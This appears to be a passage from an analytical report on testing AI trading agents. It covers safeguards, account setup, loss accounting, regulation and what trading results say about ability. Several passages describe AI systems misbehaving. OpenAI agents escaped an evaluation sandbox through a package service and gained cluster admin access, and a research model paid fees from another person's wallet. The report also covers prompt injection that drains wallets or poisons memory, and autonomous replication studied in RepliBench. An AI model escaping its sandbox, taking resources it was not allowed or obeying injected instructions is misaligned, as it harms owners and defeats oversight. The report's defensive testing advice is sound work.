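After 57 days without a serious incident, the daily rate of incidents, r, could still be about 5%, or one every 20 days. Showing that incidents happen less than once a year would take about three years without one. Running 20 copies of the agent for 55 days gives about the same number of account-days, but the evidence is as strong only if incidents affect each copy independently. That isn't always the case, since the Bankr breach hit 14 wallets at once.

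The formula also treats attacks as random, but thieves choose their targets. They have much more reason to attack a public wallet holding $200,000 than an unknown account holding $1,000. A small, unpublicized trial therefore can't establish that an agent would be safe with a large balance.

### What safeguards do to the score

Zhang and colleagues report that, besides the 15% limit per market, Prediction Arena had a harness that rejected calls to any tool outside an approved list. The agents also couldn't borrow, obtain more capital or transfer money between accounts.

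The limit on positions was there partly to make sure that the agents could keep trading after losses. That is sensible, but it means that an agent's survival is no evidence of its caution. Consider an agent that wants to stake its whole account on every bet. Without a limit, it goes broke at its first loss. With the 15% limit and one bet at a time, it still has

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

of its money after ten losses in a row. Only the log, with ten bets at the limit, would show how reckless it was.

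If the harness has a stop rule that closes every account that falls 20%, no agent's maximum drawdown will be much above 20%, and that measure can't distinguish a slightly careless agent from a reckless one. How quickly each agent reached the limit would be more informative.

Prediction Arena was therefore a fair test of what a model does with $10,000 when software restricts its orders and people check on it, but not of how it operates independently. The agents could not send money to the wrong address, so the absence of such errors is no evidence that they would avoid them.

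No sensible owner would run an agent without limits, so results from tests with limits are the useful ones, as long as the owner uses the same limits. A customer whose agent can put 60% of the account into one contract can't rely on results from a harness with a 15% cap.

The tester can find out how much a safeguard mattered by logging every action it blocked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it in time. That makes sense for judging the system, but a blocked transfer is still evidence about the agent. If the 15% limit never blocked or reduced an order, it probably had little effect, though a model may place smaller orders when its prompt mentions the limit. Running the same agent on a paper account, with the limit removed and not mentioned in the prompt, would settle this without risking real money.

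### When the agent reaches outside the test

The same paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an internal evaluation without direction from an outside attacker. OpenAI had placed each run in its own sandbox with restricted network access, and some of the models' own safeguards were switched off. The agents used a shared service for software packages to communicate between runs and reach the internet. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

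An escape like this damages a measurement because the score may have come from resources outside the test, and runs that the tester counted as separate may have worked together. Trading agents can also share resources, such as a database of notes, an API key or an account that pays their fees. If six agents write to the same notes, all six accounts may be profitable because of the same idea.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete protection, because OpenAI had restricted direct connections but not the indirect route through the package service. It disputes the conclusion, drawn by some people, that no software limits will hold a sufficiently capable agent. The diagnosis is fair, but complete protection requires someone to find every indirect route in advance, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when the protection depends on large, general-purpose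 services. A tester should therefore block known routes and also compare the agent's network traffic and spending with what the task required.

### Setting up the account

1. Open a separate account and deposit only what you could afford to lose entirely. Robinhood's dedicated accounts for agents limit the money at risk in this way, but Finder warns that an agent can read data across all of a customer's Robinhood accounts. It could copy the owner's own trades, and part of its profit would then come from the owner's judgement. A customer with no other holdings avoids this. The harness should also refuse new positions once the account has fallen by a set amount, such as 20%. With five times leverage, a 4% price move is enough to cause that loss, so the check has to run continuously.

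2. Issue a credential that can trade but not withdraw, and keep it where the model can't read it. This is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions it needs. A trade-only credential doesn't stop an outsider from steering the agent into bad trades and profiting from the other side of them. The harness can make this harder by allowing only busy markets and rejecting orders far from the current price.

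3. List the approved destinations for transfers. In most trading tests, the list can be empty. If the agent has to make payments, ordinary code should check the recipient, asset, amount and timing of each one, as CryptoSlate recommends, and a ceiling should apply to each day. With a ceiling of $200, a thief would need 50 days to empty a $10,000 account. A second language model is a poor replacement for this code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such a checker behaves unpredictably and that attackers can manipulate it too.

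4. Keep records that the agent can't edit. Besides the records needed for an audit, save every blocked action and a copy of the agent's notes after each cycle. The notes matter because they can carry an attacker's instructions forward. In one of the paper's eleven cases, a malicious document or website could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory feature, and the application then leaked the user's later conversations.

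5. Log every intervention with the time, the person, the reason, the exact change and the account value before and after. Anyone who can touch the account, the prompt or the server needs to use the log, including people who don't think of themselves as part of the trial. Approvals and rejections belong in it too. If the log is empty after two months, check it against server access records before claiming that nobody helped.

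6. Write the stop rule into code. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Besides the loss threshold, the rule should specify what happens next: whether the harness cancels waiting orders, revokes the credential and closes positions. Disconnecting an agent isn't enough, because a leveraged position can still lose money with no agent to manage it. Test the stop with a very small position before the trial.

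7. Write down how you will classify incidents before the first order. Public databases are little help with this. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, considers whether an AI system was involved and whether harm occurred. A tester also has to decide which score the loss affects and which part of the system caused it.

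| Incident | Trading score | Owner's result | Who or what it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a stolen key | Treat the loss as a withdrawal | Include the loss | Whoever or whatever exposed the key |
| An outsider steers the agent into a transfer | Treat the loss as a withdrawal | Include the loss | Model or harness, after a replay |
| An outsider steers the agent into a bad trade | Report with and without the trade | Include the loss | Model or harness, after a replay |
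| A person adds money | Treat it as a deposit | Subtract it from the gain | Operator |
| A person repairs or advises the agent | Mark the later results as assisted | Mark the later results as assisted | Operator |
| A safeguard blocks a forbidden action | No change | No change | Model, as an attempt |
| The agent uses resources it had no permission to use | Void | Void, but publish the balance | Model, and harness if it left a route open |
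| Nobody can establish the cause | Report with and without the loss | Include the loss | Unresolved |

As in the earlier comparison of models and harnesses, the tester replays the recorded message to several models in the same harness, on paper accounts, and then to the original model in a corrected harness. If nearly every model makes the payment in the old harness and the corrected one blocks it, the harness was at fault. If only the original model makes the payment, much of the blame belongs to that model, even though a better harness would have stopped the payment.

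These steps enforce the limits the tester writes down, which may be the wrong ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the gap between people's intentions and formal rules as an unsolved problem. It also lists people as a weak point, because they approve requests they don't understand and set permissions too loosely. Someone who didn't write the limits should therefore try to find a harmful action that the limits permit.

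### An account that loses 40%

Suppose an agent starts a trial with $10,000 and loses $1,000 trading in the first half. A thief then takes $2,500, and the agent loses another $500 trading in the second half, ending with $6,000.

The owner's result is −40%. Of this, theft accounts for 25 percentage points and trading for 15. But the agent's trading return is not quite −15%, because it had less money to trade with after the theft. Treating the theft as a withdrawal and multiplying the returns of the two halves gives

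(9,000/10,000) × (6,000/6,500) − 1 ≈ −16.9%.

With the same $1,500 of trading losses, the score would have been −20% if the theft had happened before the first trade and −15% if it had happened after the last one. The tester therefore needs to know when the theft happened as well as how much was stolen.

The −16.9% measures how well the agent traded the money it had, so it is the figure to use when comparing two trading prompts. The −40% is the result for an owner who left the agent in charge, and any claim that people can leave an agent in charge should include it. Publishing only the −40% would make the agent look like a much worse trader than it was, but leaving it out would hide most of the owner's loss.

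The two scores can also rank agents differently. A second agent that lost 20% on trades and nothing to theft traded worse than the first but left its owner with $2,000 more. The second agent isn't necessarily safer, because perhaps nobody tried to rob it. To compare their security, the tester would have to expose both agents to the same theft attempts, using paper accounts.

If the thief returns 80% of the money, as in the Grok case, the account ends at $8,000 and the owner's final loss is 20%. The tester should report that 20% loss next to the −40% and leave the trading score unchanged. If the agent traded differently after the theft, perhaps because its prompt showed a sudden loss, the trading score least affected by the theft is the −10% from the first half.

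### Who pays for a loss

Robinhood's customers are responsible for every trade their agents make, including losses from misinterpreted instructions or outdated information, according to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agreement for Robinhood's agents also makes customers responsible for fees and tax consequences.

These terms are harder to apply when a stranger has steered the agent into a particular trade. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* reports that in a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with the agent's actions. A customer who has also saved what the agent read could more easily show where the order came from.

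In the crypto cases, Bankr promised to cover the losses from the 14 wallets, but its developer said the missing 20% in the Grok case was a matter to discuss with the DRB community. An owner whose agent signs blockchain transfers therefore can't count on anyone to cover a loss.

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, explains that existing rules apply to US brokers whatever technology they use. Rule 3110, for example, requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA has no special rulebook for agents, but it suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its decisions, restrict its actions and involve people. It also mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. A tester needs much the same records, though FINRA presents them as things to consider, not new duties.

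*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists trade-execution agents among the kinds that firms are beginning to explore. It states that it creates no new requirements and doesn't relieve firms of existing ones. These requirements apply to brokerage firms, so a researcher who runs an agent in a personal account can't assume that the broker is supervising the agent's decisions.

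Other US rules may follow. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reported in July that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission were still building their frameworks for AI. The same month, Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were questioning the SEC about agentic trading and investor protection after Robinhood's launch. Anyone planning a trial should check the current rules and the broker's terms shortly before it starts, and save dated copies with the trial's records.

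## What a trading result says about wider ability

Most of the models in Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena lost money, but a competent human trader would often have lost money in the same position. The losses therefore don't show that language models can't trade, or that they can't be trusted with demanding work.

### Why a competent agent may earn nothing

Suppose a market price already reflects what other traders know, because anyone who knew better would trade until the price moved. An agent with only public information, such as news pages, then has nothing to add. Each contract is worth, on average, what it costs, so the agent's expected profit is zero before trading costs and slightly negative after them, whichever contracts it buys. An agent that researches for an hour has the same expected result per dollar staked as one that picks at random, so a small loss can't show which kind of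 agent produced it.

Good evidence supports the first premise. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and most entrants see the current price in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the market price. It found that 442 forecast significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

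How large a loss can be and still count as "small" depends on how much the agent trades. If an agent buys a contract worth 50 cents for 51 and pays Kalshi's fee of about 1.75 cents, it loses 5.2% of its stake. An agent that stakes its whole account once during a trial would lose about 5%, and one that does so five times would lose about 26%. In Prediction Arena, the average loss per trade on Kalshi was about $4.90, which equals these costs on a $94 trade. The agents could stake up to $1,500, so without knowing how much they actually staked, we can't rule out that costs explain the entire loss.

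### What a loss can still show

An agent with no edge in event contracts does best to hold cash. If it keeps paying 5% to place bets anyway, it has misjudged how much it knows, which is a real failing but a different one from poor forecasting. The tester may also have caused this behavior, if the prompt pushed the agent to trade.

Poor sizing can produce a much larger loss without any bad forecasts. Take an agent that makes 50 even-money bets at fair odds, with no costs, and wins exactly half. If it stakes 2% of its account each time, it ends 1% down. If it stakes 20% each time, it ends with

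(1.2 × 0.8)²⁵ ≈ 36%

of its money. A reader who sees a 64% loss will probably assume that the agent was wrong about nearly everything, when it was right half the time at even odds.

An agent is harder to excuse when its loss per dollar staked stays well above the costs over many independent bets. If prices were perfectly efficient, even terrible forecasts wouldn't lose more than the costs on average. A persistent excess loss suggests that the traders on the other side knew something the agent didn't. This can easily happen to a slow agent, which gets only the offers that faster traders have left.

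### Why some traders must earn a profit

Prices can't reflect all available information, though. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices did, nobody could make money by collecting information. People would then stop collecting it, and prices would have nothing to reflect. So prices have to be wrong often enough that traders can profit from what they find out.

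Language models can do research very cheaply, which makes an agent's trading losses harder to excuse. Suppose an analyst spends $100 on research that finds $110 of profit. An agent that could do the same research for 30 cents would keep almost all of the $110. If it still can't make money, it probably isn't finding what paid analysts find, or it finds it too late.

A trading result measures an agent against people who trade for a living. An agent that does badly isn't among the best-informed traders in that market, but it may still be capable.

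### Many copies of one strategy

Profit also depends on who else is trading. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, and sellers offer 100 contracts at 40 cents, another 100 at 41, and so on up to 49. An agent that buys the first 100 has an expected profit of $10 before fees. If ten copies of the agent, all forecasting equally well, each buy 100, they pay 40, 41, 42 cents and so on, and their expected profits total $55, an average of $5.50. The tenth copy gains 1 cent a contract, which is less than the fee, and an eleventh has no contracts left to buy.

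An agent's profits can also fall because its rivals improve. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets and that it may be too late for retail investors to profit there. He sells such a system, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, an agent whose ability stays the same will earn less each year, and a tester who compares its profits across years will see a decline that doesn't reflect its ability.

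### LiveTradeBench

If trading results measured a general ability, a model that did well in one market should tend to do well in another. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested this with 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 large US stocks and another of ten yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, and could also hold cash. The harness supplied prices, news summaries and a memory of recent observations, and the model chose what percentage to put in each asset. The simulation used live prices and pretend money, and left out fees, spreads and slippage.

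| Model | US stocks | Polymarket | Annual volatility on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.63% | +20.54% | 45% |
| Grok 4 | +4.30% | +7.38% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.15% | +1.63% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +2.72% | +1.58% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4 | +3.93% | −2.04% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.46% | −4.68% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | +3.22% | −8.35% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | +2.10% | −13.19% | 143% |
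| Llama 4 Scout | +4.65% | −16.05% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +4.46% | −18.31% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.10% | −22.40% | 115% |
| GPT-5 | +5.31% | −23.96% | 130% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +3.73% | −25.69% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | +3.55% | −30.96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | +6.25% | −33.69% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.95% | −35.15% | 102% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.45% | −40.32% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | +3.07% | −53.44% | 69% |
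| Qwen3-235B Instruct | +3.52% | −54.24% | 112% |
| o3 | +6.04% | −54.84% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | +1.78% | −57.62% | 167% |

All 21 models made money in stocks, probably more because of the stock market in those weeks than because of the models. On Polymarket, 17 lost money, and the average loss was 22%. There were no trading costs, so they can't explain the losses.

Bet size explains some of the losses. The six accounts with a volatility below 50% lost 2% on average and included all four profitable accounts, while the nine above 90% lost 37%. The agents also tended to make the same bets. On 13 October, most of them switched from NO to YES on a ceasefire in Ukraine after two optimistic headlines, but the price barely moved. With only ten markets, a few shared mistakes could account for much of the average loss.

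Yu and colleagues report that the models' Sharpe ratios for stocks and Polymarket were almost uncorrelated; the correlation calculated from their table is −0.02. They also compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that success in one market doesn't carry over to another, and that high general ability doesn't imply good trading.

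With 21 models, these correlations are very imprecise.

| Comparison | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and Polymarket | −0.02 | −0.45 to +0.42 |
| LMArena and stocks | +0.05 | −0.39 to +0.47 |
| LMArena and Polymarket | −0.38 | −0.70 to +0.06 |

None of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero, and each is compatible with a moderate relationship. The intervals should be wider, because the 21 models come from only eight families and models from the same family may trade alike.

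Luck also pushes correlations towards zero. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the differences between models that come from something other than chance, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

If luck caused half the variation in results in each market, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.3. After only 50 days, luck's share may well be larger. The results therefore don't show that trading skill fails to transfer, because they may just reflect noise in both measurements.

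The paper also tests whether the agents were guessing, by recalculating their returns with positions from k days earlier. Older positions generally did worse, by about 2% on Polymarket, and the paper presents this as proof that the agents responded to real signals. But the formula, as written, also counts fewer days when the delay is longer. At k = 16 it counts only 18 of the 50 days, so a rising stock market alone would make the delayed returns look worse. The Polymarket result is better evidence, because counting fewer days should have helped accounts that were losing money. Still, 2% is small next to losses of 22%.

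### AI forecasters in tournaments

While trading agents were losing money, AI systems were doing very well at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months.

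Metaculus also runs a stricter test, which compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 that summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

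The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. The human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with an old snapshot of people. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

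Cassi's system and the superforecasters are also the two entries that Dominus found closest to beating the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus didn't correct these for the 527 tests, because others had already singled out both entries. That reason is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's reference point, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out for leading the same leaderboard.

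### How good forecasters can lose money

This is partly because tournaments compare bots with people, whereas a trader has to beat the market price. A bot can match excellent forecasters and still have no edge over a market where those forecasters trade.

The systems differ too. Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena gave general models a fairly simple harness, while the best tournament bots are specialised. The spring 2026 winner of the bot tournament ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, according to its developer's account in Metaculus's analysis of the season. Metaculus's own bots, which give a general model a standard prompt and a news summary, missed the top ten for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November 2026 that general models were about six months behind specialised systems.

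The choice of questions matters even more. In a tournament, a bot gains by answering as many questions as it can. A trader bets only where it disagrees with the price, and those are the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. Let a be the typical size of the agent's errors and m that of the market's. If the errors are independent, an apparent edge of d is on average worth only

d × m² / (a² + m²).

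If the market is typically off by 5 points and the agent by 10, an apparent edge of 10 points is worth only 2 points. At a price of 50 cents, Kalshi's fee takes nearly all of that.

Bet sizing then makes things worse. An agent that believes in the 10-point edge would stake 20% of its account under the Kelly formula. If the true probability is 52%, its account would shrink by an average of 1.2% a bet even without fees, and the agent would eventually go broke despite having a real edge.

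Some evidence suggests that agents mishandle this step. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells auditing software for agents, ran 56 agents on Polymarket during the football World Cup. It says 68% would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. All the agents bet on the same 103 matches, so a few results could have swayed that percentage. The company also counts as mistakes the 24% of bets that went against the outcome the agent's reasoning most supported. Some of those may have been good bets, because an agent that gives the favourite a 60% chance should bet against it if the market price implies 70%.

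Some AI forecasters report trading profits. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is about sixteen doublings in a row. If a million people each tried sixteen double-or-nothing bets at fair odds, about 15 would succeed. The developer may well have been skilled, but the final balance isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. Hürriyet Daily News describes him as using AI tools, so the result isn't evidence about an agent trading alone either.

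### Earning and spending money without people

Safety researchers also care about whether an agent can earn, keep and spend money without people, because such an agent could pay for its own computing power and would be harder to shut down. *RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, splits the ability to replicate autonomously into obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing them on new computers and continuing to run there. The Institute found that the models of the time could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting deployments. It concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

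The best of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. By this measure, a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score about 52%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This scoring is sensible for assessing a danger, because one success may be enough to cause harm, but it would be a poor way to assess a business, which also has to pay for its failed attempts.

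A trading loss gives little reassurance about any of this, because an agent can cover its bills without beating a market. One accepted $200 freelance job would pay for at least six weeks of the model costs estimated earlier for a trading agent, about $1.60 to $4.70 a day. Renting hardware to run a copy of a large model would cost far more. An agent could also steal, as the OpenAI research model did when it paid its fees from somebody else's wallet, which didn't require any trading skill.

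A trading profit is also weaker evidence than it seems that an agent could support itself, because people opened the accounts, supplied the capital and built the harness in the published trials. A self-supporting agent would have to manage these steps, among others, alone. A test of that ability therefore has to include them, in a controlled setting where the agent can't reach real accounts or harm anyone.

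### What a failed run leaves open

In most tests, a success shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might have succeeded with another prompt or tool. For example, ForecastBench's baseline models forecast barely better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. Adding that price to the prompt raised their score by about 16 points. In trading, even a success is weak evidence of ability until somebody repeats it.

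Anyone claiming that a model can't make money has to try hard to make it succeed, using several harnesses, specialised tools and sensible staking rules. If the model still makes no money, the claim becomes more plausible, but only for that model.

A trading result goes out of date quickly. The gap between Metaculus's bots and its professional forecasters fell from 20 points to about 1 in under a year. Losses from early 2026 therefore don't describe the agents of late 2026. Newer models probably forecast better, but they wouldn't necessarily make a profit, because many of the agents they would trade against have probably improved too.
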